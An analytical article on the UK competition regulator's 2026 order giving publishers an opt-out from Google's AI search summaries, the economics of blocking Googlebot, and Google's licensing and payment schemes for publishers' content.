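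Soon after the proposal came out, Google wrote in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was "exploring" a way for sites to opt out of only the AI features. Search Engine Journal noted that by March Google was "developing" one.

The CMA issued its final order on 3 June 2026. The *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their pages for AI training and grounding. Publishers must be able to apply the controls for grounding AI summaries to a folder of a site or to a single page. The order covers AI answers shown to people in the United Kingdom, and it protects publishers in any country if Google uses their pages in those answers.

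Most of the order took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to provide the page-level control, as PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* sets out. The order runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or withdraws it.

Several safeguards are meant to stop Google from weakening the choice:

- Google must not push a site down the ordinary results, or otherwise disadvantage it there, for opting out.
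- It must not get around a publisher's refusal by acquiring the same pages from another source.
- It must adapt the controls as its AI products change.
- It must tell publishers how people engage with their content in the summaries.
- It must take reasonable steps to credit the content it uses clearly and accurately, and give readers a clear way to reach it.

The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* explain how the regulator reads these rules. A publisher that opts out should not lose its snippets, as it would have under the older control. The ban on retaliation covers changes meant to disadvantage sites that opt out, but the CMA accepts that Google may be unable to prevent every side effect on its rankings. A publisher whose ranking falls after it opts out would have trouble showing whether the drop was retaliation or a side effect.

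The CMA imposed a second order on 17 June that may help with this. The *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. According to TechHelp's *The UK just set legal limits on how Google runs search*, the order comes into force on 17 December and also bars Google from ranking a site differently for opting out.

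### What Google and the publishers argued about

The CMA changed its proposal between January and June, mostly in the publishers' favour. The January version left out fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a particular job, in this case writing AI summaries. Publishers warned that Google could fine-tune a model on their articles instead of looking them up. Google replied that a control over fine-tuning had nothing to do with lost traffic and could make Search worse at judging how relevant the withheld pages were. The CMA added fine-tuning to the order, but the order does not require Google to remove what a model has already learned, which Google said was not feasible.

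Google also resisted the page-level control. It argued that it would have to repeatedly refetch pages to check their settings, burdening both itself and publishers, and that readers would get an inconsistent service. The CMA found no evidence of the extra crawling and noted that Google already obeys page-by-page instructions for other purposes. Google later agreed that it could build the control given nine months. The CMA considered page-level control important because many sites have some articles they could withdraw without serious harm and others they couldn't.

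Publishers lost on other points. Many wanted separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode, since a newspaper might accept a short summary above its link but not a long conversation that replaces it. Google told the CMA that the two products increasingly work as one. The CMA thought separate switches could also be effective but would add complexity and weren't necessary. Some publishers wanted Google to need their permission before using any of their content. The order instead leaves it to publishers to opt out, and the switch is set to include every site until its owner changes it.

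The biggest disagreement was over Googlebot. The BBC, the Guardian's owner, DMG Media and others wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. They argued a publisher could then see from its own records what Google was collecting and why, and block one crawler without trusting Google to honour a setting. Google called this an extreme remedy that would disrupt Search.

The CMA concluded that separate crawlers and better controls would be about equally effective, but that the crawlers would cost much more. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, according to a figure the CMA cites, so a second crawler on that scale would burden websites as well as Google. The CMA also argued that separate crawlers wouldn't remove the need for trust, because Google could still pass pages between its own systems. That is a fair point, but it means publishers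 depend on the CMA to find out what happens inside Google.

For that, the CMA will rely largely on Google's own reports, which are due every six months in the first year and then annually if all goes well. Several publishers had asked for an independent audit at the start. The CMA decided it didn't need one yet, although it can commission one later.

In March, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026) predicted that the proposed rules would fail because they did not address the causes of Google's market power. If publishers depend on Google for readers, a right to refuse part of its service may be of little use. The CMA, however, expects its order to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google.

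### From a British test to a worldwide switch

Google announced its opt-out control on the day of the order. The control took effect on 17 June, at first only for British sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reports that Google widened access over the summer and had extended it to all websites worldwide by 31 August.

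An American or German publisher therefore has the same switch as a British one, but less protection. The British order covers the publisher's choice only for searches made in the United Kingdom. For searches in other countries, the publisher relies on Google's promise, in its June announcement, not to use the setting as a ranking signal in other parts of Search, and the order wouldn't stop Google from changing that policy there.

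The switch works for a whole site, a subdomain or a folder. In Search Console, each part of a site follows the setting of the part above it unless the owner chooses otherwise. A newspaper could exclude everything at example.com except example.com/sport, or exclude only example.com/recipes. Google says that changes generally take effect in a day or two, although some pages take longer to disappear from the summaries.

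Excluding content by folder is easier for some publishers than others. A magazine that keeps its recipes in one folder can easily withdraw them from AI summaries. A newspaper that files everything by date keeps its explainers, which summaries replace most easily, in the same folders as its breaking news. Until Google provides the page-level control, the newspaper has to move its articles, exclude both kinds together or use nosnippet on individual pages.

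A web-wide standard could eventually change these arrangements. On 30 October, Google's *Changelog* recorded that the company intends to support a shared signal that sites can use to state their preferences on AI training in a form any crawler can read. That signal concerns training, not the summaries, but the CMA has said that if other industry standards emerge, it will consider whether its requirement for folder and page controls is still appropriate.

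The order also calls for an explanation of links, which Google published in November, and click figures, which it released two days before the December deadline. Beyond totals, the CMA wants publishers to be able to identify which visitors came from an AI summary, so that they can measure how long those visitors stay and whether they subscribe. Publishers could then test Google's claim about better clicks without relying on Google's definition of quality.

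### What happens to a site that leaves

There is little public evidence about sites that have left the AI summaries. According to Southern's report, one site got 21% of its Google clicks from the AI features. If it had left and kept all its other clicks, it would have lost that 21% and needed about 27% more clicks on its ordinary links to make up the difference.

A site that opts out on its own seems unlikely to see an increase of that size, because the opt-out control removes only that site and leaves the summary on the page. Agarwal and Sen's experiment hid the whole summary.

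In a hypothetical example, people make 10,000 searches that bring up a summary, and one newspaper receives a tenth of all clicks to outside sites. At the experiment's rates, every 100 searches produce 37 outside clicks with a summary and 62 without one. About 7% of those 37 clicks are on links inside the summary.

| What publishers do | Clicks to the newspaper | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All stay in | 370 | |
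| The newspaper leaves alone | 344 | −7% |
| So many sites leave that Google shows no summary | 620 | +68% |

Publishers would gain a lot if they all left, but one that left alone would lose a little, so each has a reason to wait for the others. The example assumes that the summary is just as good without the newspaper, and losing one more explainer on egg prices would make little difference. A publisher with information that nobody else has is in a better position, since Google might have to show a poorer summary without it, or none at all.

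Speakers at a 30 June event held by the trade publication Press Gazette nonetheless urged publishers to experiment with opting out. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reports the argument that it would be a waste if no publishers used a right they had campaigned for. One of the speakers, Eugene Huang, co-founded Prorata, which sponsored the discussion.

The folder setting lets a publisher test withdrawal on part of its site. A magazine could withdraw its gardening section from the AI summaries for two months, leave its cookery section in, and compare how their search traffic changes. Gardening and cookery have different seasons, so it would also need traffic data from the same months in earlier years. The test would show how withdrawing affects the traffic of one publisher acting alone, but not what would happen if many publishers withdrew.

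The regulator should provide better evidence. Google's reports to the CMA must include data on how publishers use each control, and the CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a non-confidential version. The regulator also plans to look at which kinds of publishers opt out, what stops others from doing so, and whether the order helps publishers keep their traffic.

### Rivals, copies and vanishing headlines

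A publisher that opts out can still find its reporting in a summary. If a newspaper reveals that egg producers have been fixing prices, other sites will rewrite the story within hours, and Google can summarise their versions. Google acknowledges on its help page that content from other sites "may appear similar to yours". The summary would then link to the sites that copied the story rather than to the newspaper that paid for the investigation.

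The order doesn't prevent this. It gives publishers control over the pages Google collects from their sites, but not over facts that other people repeat. Publishers also objected to an exception for open-source datasets, which are downloadable collections of web pages. The Financial Times, DMG Media and others told the CMA that Google could find withdrawn articles there, sometimes in collections of doubtful legality. The CMA decided that Google may use these datasets if their makers obtained the content legally, since they are open to everyone. Google may not knowingly pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out.

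Opting out could also remove a publisher from some Top Stories results, because Google sometimes puts Top Stories inside an AI Overview. John Shehata of NewzDash, which tracks news in search results, found that the usual separate Top Stories row didn't appear in those cases. He expects sites that opt out to disappear from the row inside the summary, according to Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google's AI search features means now*. Google hasn't confirmed this.

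If he is right, a newspaper that opts out would have no headline in Top Stories on those searches. The publisher order's ban on retaliation might not help, because it covers only search results outside the AI features. As Google moves more of the results page into those features, a site that opts out loses more of its presence in Search. The CMA said in June that it would monitor the changes Google announced in May, which brought AI further into Search.

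### Deals that rule out leaving

Tobitt also reports that Google has threatened to exclude publishers from its trial AI deals if they opt out of AI Overviews. A publisher that opted out would then lose the chance of a fee as well as the clicks from the summaries.

The British order seems to allow such a condition. Google may not penalise a publisher in the ordinary results for opting out, but the CMA states that Google may promote the benefits of staying in and negotiate an agreement over how a publisher uses the controls. The reason is that the CMA wanted publishers to be able to withhold their content so that Google would have to offer something in return, and a publisher that could accept payment and then withdraw its content would have little to sell.

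A publisher's bargaining power depends on how much its absence would affect Google's summaries. Losing one regional newspaper would have little effect, so Google has little reason to pay it to stay. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? therefore asked the CMA to speed up work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA replied that the order would help to correct the imbalance in bargaining power. It said it would monitor whether publishers could secure fair payment and bring forward further measures if they couldn't.

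## What would a publisher gain or lose by blocking Google?

A publisher that blocked Google today would give up most of the readers it still gets from search for a chance at a paid licence later. That is a bad trade for most publishers, and none of the six companies in the Journal's report appears to have blocked Google by November 2026. But publishers have less to lose from blocking each time their search traffic falls, so Google has more reason to believe the threat than it did two years ago.

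Blocking Googlebot entirely would remove a publisher's site from Google's ordinary search results as well as its AI summaries.

### What each company has at stake

Mike Reed threatened that USA Today Co. would block Google if search traffic kept falling. Griffin reports that in November Reed told investors search traffic was lower than a year earlier but had not fallen further between the second and third quarters. If his August guess of nine to fifteen months still holds, a block would come between May and November 2027.

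Reed has called the company's search revenue small, according to PPC Land, and it probably is relative to the whole business. Indirect advertising, which depends heavily on passing visitors, brings in about $100 million a year. Search supplied 12% of pageviews at Chartbeat's North American publishers in the third quarter. If the same share applies to the company, readers from Google account for about $12 million of that advertising, well under 1% of the company's revenue.

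But the company has $953 million of debt and little cash to spare. Losing $3 million a quarter would have taken about 15% of its free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) in the second quarter and 70% in the third. The true loss would be larger, because the ads the company sells directly also need pageviews. Management is already cutting costs by $100 million a year, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%*.

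Some of the company's other plans fit poorly with leaving Google. It is developing branded content that AI tools can easily find. Zack Zerndt, its director of search product, said in the summer that his team was looking for search results where rival publishers had pulled back, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*.

People Inc. has far more to lose. Digiday's *People Inc. CEO* reports that Google Search supplied about 21% of the company's traffic in the second quarter, and that 57% of its digital revenue depended on visits to its sites. That share was about $166 million, so if readers from Google were worth as much as any others, blocking Google would have put about $35 million a quarter at risk. The company's other digital revenue, from sources such as events, licensing and social media, had grown by only $17 million a quarter over the previous year.

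Visits to People Inc.'s main brands fell 22% in that quarter, but revenue from visits held level because advertising rates rose. Each remaining visit therefore earned more, so the company would lose more revenue for each one it gave up. By the third quarter, higher rates no longer made up for the lost visits. Visits fell 26% and digital advertising revenue fell 8%, while licensing revenue rose 49% to $52.7 million, according to *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026).

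If The Economist left Google, its existing subscribers would keep paying. Much of the damage would come later, as fewer new readers subscribed. Suppose a subscription costs $200 a year and a publication gets a million visits from search. If one visit in a thousand leads to a subscription, those visits bring in $200,000 in the first year, but if only one in twenty thousand does, they bring in $10,000. A subscription publisher needs to know roughly how often search visits lead to subscriptions before it can estimate how much revenue it would lose by blocking Google.

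Reuters has less at risk, because its contracts with other businesses don't depend on whether people can find its public website. It would also gain less, because newspapers and websites that buy its stories publish them on their own pages, where Google could still collect them.

Reddit may have the most to offer Google, since few other sites hold so much first-hand experience and opinion. It also has a large advertising business to protect. Quartz reports that data licensing, including contracts with Google and OpenAI, brought in $39 million of Reddit's $663 million in revenue in the first quarter. Most of the other $624 million came from advertising, and losing just over 6% of that $624 million would equal losing all of Reddit's licensing revenue.

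After signing its 2024 contract with Google, Reddit blocked other search engines from its recent posts, according to PPC Land. Those search engines presumably sent it far fewer readers than Google does. Reddit could also let Google's AI training licence lapse while still allowing Googlebot to index its pages.

### Why the threat gets cheaper as traffic falls

A hypothetical publisher earns $100 million a year in digital revenue, including $20 million from readers who arrive through Google. Its Google traffic then halves, cutting that $20 million to $10 million. If the publisher blocks Google and a quarter of the remaining Google readers come directly to the site instead, it loses another $7.5 million a year.

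Suppose the publisher thinks that blocking Google for a year might persuade it to buy a licence worth $5 million a year for five years, or $25 million in total. Blocking is worth trying only if the chance of success, multiplied by $25 million, is greater than the cost of the block.

| Yearly revenue through Google | Cost of a one-year block | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
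| $20 million | $15 million | 60% |
| $10 million | $7.5 million | 30% |
| $5 million | $3.75 million | 15% |
| $2 million | $1.5 million | 6% |

If a block would cost $20 million, the publisher would need to be fairly confident that Google would give in, but at $2 million the block could be worthwhile even if that were unlikely. Google can make the same calculation, so it has good reason to dismiss the threat at $20 million and less reason at $2 million. The table assumes that readers come back as soon as the block ends and that Google would not have paid otherwise. If some readers don't come back, the block costs more.

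The share of readers who come directly matters almost as much. A block that would cost $10 million a year if no readers came directly would cost $5 million if half did and $9 million if only a tenth did. A publisher can easily overestimate this share, because many loyal readers reach its site by typing its name into Google.

A publisher's threat to block Google is easier to believe when the publisher has less search revenue to lose, but carrying it out wouldn't do Google any more harm. Google would lose the same articles whether the publisher had been earning $20 million from search or $2 million. A small site whose search traffic has collapsed can block Google at almost no cost, and Google may never notice.

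Google can also influence how much publishers would lose by blocking it. David Buttle, who founded SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on AI standards, believes Google wants to send publishers just enough traffic to keep them from leaving, without paying them. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* that Buttle sees Google's recent efforts to make links more prominent as part of this strategy.

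The opt-out control is a cheaper way to keep pages out of the AI summaries than a full block. If links inside the summaries bring the invented publisher 7% to 21% of its Google clicks, as the few available estimates suggest, opting out with $10 million at stake would cost roughly $0.7 million to $2.1 million a year, compared with $7.5 million for a full block. A full block would also remove its pages from the ordinary results, which makes sense as a way to force a negotiation but isn't needed to keep articles out of AI answers.

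### Why nobody wants to leave first

When one publisher leaves, Google can usually show another instead. Search Engine Land makes this argument about the opt-out control. A publisher that blocks Google entirely loses more than one that opts out, because it also gives up its ordinary search links.

Each departure also makes staying more attractive. If ten publishers like the one above each earn $10 million a year through Google, the first to leave loses $7.5 million, and the other nine gain about $830,000 each if they pick up all its lost readers. Once five have left, the remaining five earn $17.5 million each. The next to leave would lose $15 million, half from its original readers and half from readers it had gained from rivals.

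In practice some readers would settle for the AI summary, so the publishers that stayed would gain less. But the pressure to stay would ease only once enough publishers had left to make Google's results noticeably worse and Google preferred to pay. Zerndt's search for openings left by rivals shows that this pressure exists even inside a company whose chief executive talks about leaving.

Search traffic has fallen at some publishers and risen at others. The Journal's corrected Semrush estimates, which compare twelve-month averages, show it down 44% at The Washington Post, 35% at Reuters and 28% at USA Today, but up about 16% at The Guardian and 15% at the BBC. PPC Land also cites a study of 44 large American publishers whose combined search traffic had risen 5% since AI Overviews launched, with the gains concentrated among the best-known names. Publishers whose traffic has grown have little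 reason to join others in blocking Google, and if they stayed, Google could do without the others much more easily.

The corrections also lowered the most dramatic figure in the original article, a drop of more than 85% in Business Insider's search traffic. The corrected drop was 31% between June 2025 and June 2026. CNN's search traffic also fell 31%, and Politico's fell 20%.

Publishers could try to solve the problem by agreeing to leave together, but competition law may forbid it. An agreement among competitors to withhold supply until a customer pays more is a boycott. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. Publishers could argue that Google's dominance justifies a joint response, but the lawyers lost even though they also faced one powerful buyer.

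Members of Congress have proposed the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would give news publishers an antitrust exemption to bargain jointly. Without that exemption, American publishers face less legal risk if each decides alone whether to block Google.

### What happened when others tried

Axel Springer, the German group that now owns Politico, tried a milder step than blocking Google in 2014. It wanted Google to pay for a licence, so for two weeks it withheld the snippets and pictures that accompanied links to four of its sites, but kept the headlines and links. Axel Springer said that visits from Google Search fell by 40% and visits from Google News by 80%, and it let Google show the snippets and pictures again without paying.

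A full block would be harsher than what Axel Springer did, because it would also remove the links. Axel Springer's search listing was also more valuable then, because Google did not yet place AI answers above the results. Its experience is still a good guide to what happens when one publisher weakens its listing while competitors keep theirs.

Google closed its Spanish Google News service in December 2014, after Spain passed a law requiring news aggregators to pay publishers for excerpts. In *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, Athey, Mobius and Pál (2021) compared people who had used the service with similar people who had not. After the closure, the former users viewed about 10% fewer pages on publishers' sites. Small publishers bore most of the loss, and large ones saw no significant change in overall traffic.

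That result might encourage a company as well known as USA Today Co., but the Spanish closure was much less severe than a block would be. Google Search still listed Spanish newspapers. Google also closed its news service for every publisher at once, so none lost its place there to a rival.

Google's test in Europe is the closest evidence on what would happen if many publishers left together. For about two and a half months from November 2024, Google removed results from European news publishers for 1% of users in eight EU countries. It reported in March 2025 that these users used its services 0.8% less and that its Search ad revenue did not change. If the result still holds, even a mass departure would cost Google very little in the short run.

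The test has weaknesses as a guide to 2026. Google designed it, ran it and published the result during a dispute over what it should pay for news. The test also came before AI Overviews had spread through most of Europe, so it measured the value of news links. Google's summaries now need fresh reporting to answer questions about current events. People may also take longer than a few months to change search engines. Still, publishers who expect Google to pay quickly once they leave have no comparable evidence.

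Some publishers have blocked other AI companies' crawlers while staying in Google Search. One study cited by PPC Land found that publishers that did this had a lasting 23.1% decline in monthly visits, or 13.9% in a panel that measured human browsing. Another study, covering November 2022 to May 2024, estimated the loss at about 7% and attributed it mainly to publishers' names appearing less often in AI answers.

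The larger estimates seem too high to be the effect of blocking. Chatbots supply less than 1% of pageviews across Chartbeat's network, so losing their links could not directly remove 14% of human visits. Readers might remember a newspaper's name from a chatbot's answer and visit later, but that would have to happen very often to explain a drop that large. Publishers that were already losing readers may also have been more likely to block. These studies provide little evidence about what publishers would lose by blocking Googlebot, which brings readers as well as collecting material for AI.

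### What the six companies did after July

People Inc. was the first to back away from blocking Google. On 4 August, two weeks after the Journal's report, Neil Vogel told investors that the company was "clearly not turning this off now" (Tobitt, 2026, *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'*). He said that turning off AI would also mean turning off search, but that reason no longer applied four weeks later, when the opt-out control became available worldwide.

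By June, before the Journal's report appeared, Reuters was blocking AI bots by default and admitting only crawlers it had approved, according to *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026). It had not decided to block Google's search crawler. Phil Andraos, who runs its digital business, told Digiday that Reuters was "continuously evaluating this trade-off".

| Company | Latest reported position | Date |
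|---|---|---|
| USA Today Co. | No block announced; expects one or two AI licensing deals by the end of the year | November 2026 |
| People Inc. | Not blocking for now, but keeping the option under review | August 2026 |
| Reuters | Weighing a block on its public news site | Summer 2026 |
| The Economist | Not planning to leave Google; has not tested the opt-out control | November 2026 |
| Politico | Staff have discussed making readers register for free articles | July 2026 |
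| Reddit | Negotiating with Google over a new contract | July 2026 |

Publishers were slow even to leave the AI summaries, a smaller step than blocking Google. In November, Chris Dicker, whose company Candr Media owns the product-review site Trusted Reviews, said "everyone is holding off" until Google released figures on clicks from its AI features, according to Abu-Fadel. He was also wary of changing anything around Black Friday, when review sites earn much of their money.

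Google released the figures on 1 December. Digiday reported that publishers were studying them to decide whether to opt out of the AI summaries.

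## Could payments from Google replace the lost visits?

At the rates reported so far, Google's payments probably can't replace the lost visits for most publishers. A few large companies may have done better, but Google and its partners keep the terms of those deals secret. Google buys content through several schemes, and publishers sell something different in each.

### What Google is buying

Google can use a newspaper's article on egg prices in three ways. It can train a model on the article, along with billions of other pages. It can look the article up when somebody asks about egg prices and base an answer on it, which is called grounding. It can also show part of the article, or a summary of it, under the newspaper's name.

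Google has resisted paying for training. Its June policy paper argued that training on public web pages should remain legal and that owners who object can opt out through settings such as Google-Extended. The "value exchange" it accepted in the same paper covers grounding and specialised material that isn't on the public web. Brooker reports that Google called deals for non-public material the ones "most likely to be sustainable". According to Digiday's *The Rundown*, Google took a similar position in testimony to British lawmakers. It was willing to pay for access but not for training, and would not define AI Overviews as a use of journalism that requires payment.

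The table is tidier than Google's own list of its schemes. It combines that list, from *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem* (Erickson), with later reports and the Reddit contract.

| Scheme | What Google pays for | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| News AI pilot | Wider rights to news content, special ways of delivering it, and experimental AI features | More than 400 publications |
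| AI contribution pilot | Content that contributes significantly to AI answers | About 100 publishers |
| Extended News Previews | Display of press content in Search, including its AI features | More than 5,500 European publications |
| News Showcase | Stories that publishers select for Google's news products | More than 2,800 partners in 33 countries |
| Non-public content deals | Access to specialised material, such as educational content | Not disclosed |
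| Reddit contract | Training on Reddit's posts | Reddit |

Google already pays publishers through Extended News Previews, at least partly for display in AI answers. However, according to Google's *The Extended News Previews Program*, the program is limited to European Union countries that have adopted Article 15, a copyright rule that gives press publishers rights over the online use of their work.

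### The news pilot

In July 2025 Google was trying to recruit about 20 national outlets for its News AI pilot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google in Licensing Talks With News Groups, Following AI Rivals* (2025). The pilot started that December with partners including The Washington Post, and had more than 200 publications by June 2026. On 15 October 2026 Google announced in *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026) that the number had doubled. The new members included CNN, Axios and the Financial Times, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026). Google counts publications rather than companies, and one company can own dozens.

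Members receive money and a chance to try new features, and in return they give Google "enhanced content rights", a phrase that could cover many uses of their work. Sam Felix, who negotiates partnerships for CNN, said Google's tools would help the network "explore new ways to discover and engage audiences".

Publishers in the pilot were supplying articles for AI-written overviews in Google News and the Gemini chatbot. In June, Google wanted them to grant much broader rights as well or lose their fees, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) also reported that the new permissions would let Google train its models on the content. Google had reportedly threatened to drop pilot members that opted out of AI Overviews.

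The request is odd because Google says it needs no licence to train on public pages. It may have wanted permission as protection in case a court disagrees, or to cover articles behind paywalls. A publisher that accepts gives up more than the visits it loses to today's summaries, because the effects of training are hard to remove from a model. CNN said its agreement fits its strategy of protecting its intellectual property, but neither side has disclosed whether the October deals include training.

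### The test of payments for AI answers

The AI contribution pilot comes closer to paying for the use that publishers complain about. The first public sign of it was a few links in Google's help pages in April 2026. Search Engine Roundtable guessed in *Google Search Console Testing AI Contribution Report* (2026) that the links led to a report on how often AI answers cited a site.

*Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reported on 14 September that Google is piloting a scheme that pays publishers when it judges that their content "significantly" contributed to an answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini. Publishers in the pilot see their earnings for the month in an extra panel in Search Console, but Google doesn't show how it calculated the sum or which articles earned it. One person described the scheme as "quite black box", and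 critics called it a legal fig leaf, presumably because even small payments would help Google argue that it compensates publishers. Google confirmed the pilot and called it an early test of how to reward high-quality content.

Two weeks later, The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reported the scale of the payments. One publisher had earned more than $1 million over a year and another had received $50,000 to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026). Keys (2026), describing the same report in *Google pays some news publishers as AI-generated results dominate search*, instead writes that several smaller publications had each received an amount in that range since they joined. A few received well under $1,000 a month.

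These sums can be compared with the lost visits by valuing each visit at 3 cents, based on the advertising rates in the first section's invented example.

| Payment | Visits that would earn the same from advertising |
|---|---|
| $1,000 in a month | 33,000 |
| $55,000 in total | 1.8 million |
| $1 million in a year | 33 million, or 2.8 million a month |

A small site that got 100,000 visits a month from Google and lost 40% of them would lose $1,200 a month in advertising, so a payment of $1,000 would nearly make up for it. Even the biggest payment would make little difference to a publisher as large as USA Today Co., which has 161 million visitors a month. This may be why Davies and Guaglione found that the pilot appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones. The small sites in the pilot that received well under $1,000 may have lost much more than they were paid.

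### Reddit's contract

Reddit has the best-documented deal with Google. Google has paid it about $60 million a year since 2024 for the right to train AI models on its posts, according to Quartz. Reddit's shares fell 5.9% before the market opened when the Journal reported in July that the company was reconsidering the deal, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *Reddit与谷歌AI协议谈判遇阻 股价重挫近6%* (2026). Quartz put Wednesday's fall at 9% but did not say whether that was the closing figure.

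Either fall looks large for a contract worth $15 million a quarter, or about 2% of Reddit's revenue at the time. Licensing costs Reddit very little, so the contract makes up a larger share of its profit than of its revenue. Investors may also have worried that Reddit would lose visitors if it quarreled with Google.

Reddit's later results show why its executives were asking whether the deal was still worthwhile. *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $895 million, and *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $847 million of that came from advertising. The other $48 million included licence fees from Google and OpenAI. In October, visits from search fell by an average of more than a million a week. Reddit warned that its daily audience could shrink by a low double-digit percentage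 in the fourth quarter if the trend continued.

If Reddit's advertising revenue fell by 10% along with its audience, the company would lose about $85 million a quarter, more than five times what Google pays it. That hasn't happened so far. Advertising revenue rose 54% in the third quarter even though daily users stalled at 130.3 million, so people who arrive from search may be worth less to advertisers than regular users.

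CFi.CN described the renewal talks as deadlocked in July, though Quartz reported only that the companies were talking. Neither company appears to have announced a renewal by early November. Reddit has since found another way to put pressure on Google. According to *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026), it planned to start testing a version of the site in the fourth quarter that only logged-in users can read, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it.

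Google believes it can train on public pages for free, but it is willing to pay for non-public material. Reddit could make its posts non-public by requiring a login. This would also hide them from Googlebot, and Reddit would lose more search visitors unless it made an exception for the crawler. A news site has less to sell this way, because rivals soon report the same facts in public.

### Three ways to set a price

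Google pays Reddit a flat fee. OpenAI and other companies have also made large lump-sum deals with news publishers. A flat fee gives the publisher predictable income, but the fee stays the same however much the buyer uses the content. Google agreed to Reddit's fee in the year it launched AI Overviews and has since shown summaries on far more searches.

A second method is to pay publishers a set amount each time an answer draws on their work. A third is to give them a share of the money from advertisements shown beside the answer.

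In an invented example, a national newspaper contributes to 10 million AI answers a month and a gardening site contributes to 200,000. Each answer reduces visits to outside sites by about 0.25, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. If four sources share that loss equally, each publisher loses about 6 visits, worth 3 cents each, for every 100 answers it contributes to.

Google earns $5 in advertising per thousand answers drawn from the newspaper. It earns $40 per thousand answers drawn from the gardening site, because people who ask about lawnmowers are often about to buy one.

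| Per month | Newspaper | Gardening site |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue lost | $18,000 | $360 |
| Flat fee, negotiated | $25,000 | Nothing |
| $2 per thousand answers | $20,000 | $400 |
| 10% of the advertising beside the answers | $5,000 | $800 |

The newspaper would choose the flat fee. The gardening site would get no offer because it is too small for Google to bother negotiating with. If the number of answers doubled the next year, the newspaper's loss would rise to $36,000 a month, but its fee would stay at $25,000.

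Payment per use follows the losses most closely, since both depend on the number of answers. It also treats the two publishers alike. A share of advertising revenue works well for the gardening site but falls far short of the newspaper's losses. News publishers would generally do badly under this method because few advertisers want to appear beside an answer about a war or a court case, however much the reporting cost.

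The contribution pilot resembles payment per use, but Google also decides how much each contribution was worth. A publisher whose monthly payment halves can't tell whether Google used fewer of its articles or valued them less. A published rate and a count of answers would let publishers check their payments.

### Paying for an archive that nobody cites

Publishers can also charge earlier, when a program fetches a page. TollBit, whose technology runs on more than 7,000 publishers' sites, sends AI crawlers to a gate where they must pay or leave. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, offered a similar "pay per crawl" system in 2025 but switched to payment per use in July 2026. A gate works only against crawlers that a publisher can do without, and few publishers can do without Googlebot.

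The choice between the two methods matters because AI systems retrieve much more than they use. Pachal cites research by the company AirOps on more than 548,000 pages, which found that only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieved reached its final answers. AI companies can reasonably argue that they shouldn't pay for material they don't use.

Pachal argues that the other 85% still has value. An uncited page can shape an answer by helping the model understand the subject, and he points to an Ahrefs study in which ChatGPT relied heavily on Reddit in this way but rarely credited it. A page that doesn't help answer one question may also help answer another. A newspaper's report on a bird flu outbreak ten years ago might go unused until the next outbreak, when people want to know how long egg prices took to recover. Whoever runs the index benefits from having the report available even while it goes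 unused.

By this reasoning, a company should pay only for what it uses if it just writes answers, but for the whole collection if it builds an index. Google does both. But a fee for every stored page would reward volume, and websites can now generate millions of worthless pages with AI. Google would need to judge quality before paying, which would give it the same discretion that publishers dislike in the contribution pilot.

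By a rough calculation, the amount publishers would receive depends heavily on whether Google pays for every page it retrieves or only for those it uses in summaries. At the experiment's rates, a thousand summaries take about 250 visits from outside sites, worth $7.50 in advertising. Exa, a company that crawls the web and sells the results to AI developers, charges $1 per thousand pages of full text. If each summary used four pages, payment at that price would raise $4 per thousand summaries, about half the loss. If Google retrieved pages as liberally as ChatGPT does, it would fetch about 27 pages to find those four, and payment for all of them would raise $27 per thousand summaries.

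Publishers receive nothing like this from Exa's business today. Jonathan Roberts of People Inc. told Pachal that such brokers "do not create things, they resell things."

### What Google's links are worth

Google regards its payments as an addition to the valuable traffic it already sends to websites. Markham Erickson, its vice president for public policy, wrote in June that AI should be "a springboard to the wider web" and that Search drives "billions of clicks to websites every day".

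Google is right that the links are worth much more than its payments. If "billions" means 2 billion clicks a day, and each click is worth 3 cents, the links bring websites about $22 billion a year.

Under the same assumptions, there would be about 2.4 billion clicks a day without AI summaries. Summaries on 43% of searches would remove about 17% of those clicks, which would be worth about $4.5 billion a year. News sites, with 5% of the clicks, would have lost about $220 million of that.

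The contribution pilot can't come close to that amount. If one publisher received $1 million a year and each of the other 99 received $60,000, Google would be paying about $7 million a year, and some of the recipients aren't news publishers. To cover the news sites' loss through the news pilot, Google would have to pay the 400 publications an average of about $560,000 a year each. It may well pay some national titles that much, but there is no sign that it pays all 400 at that rate.

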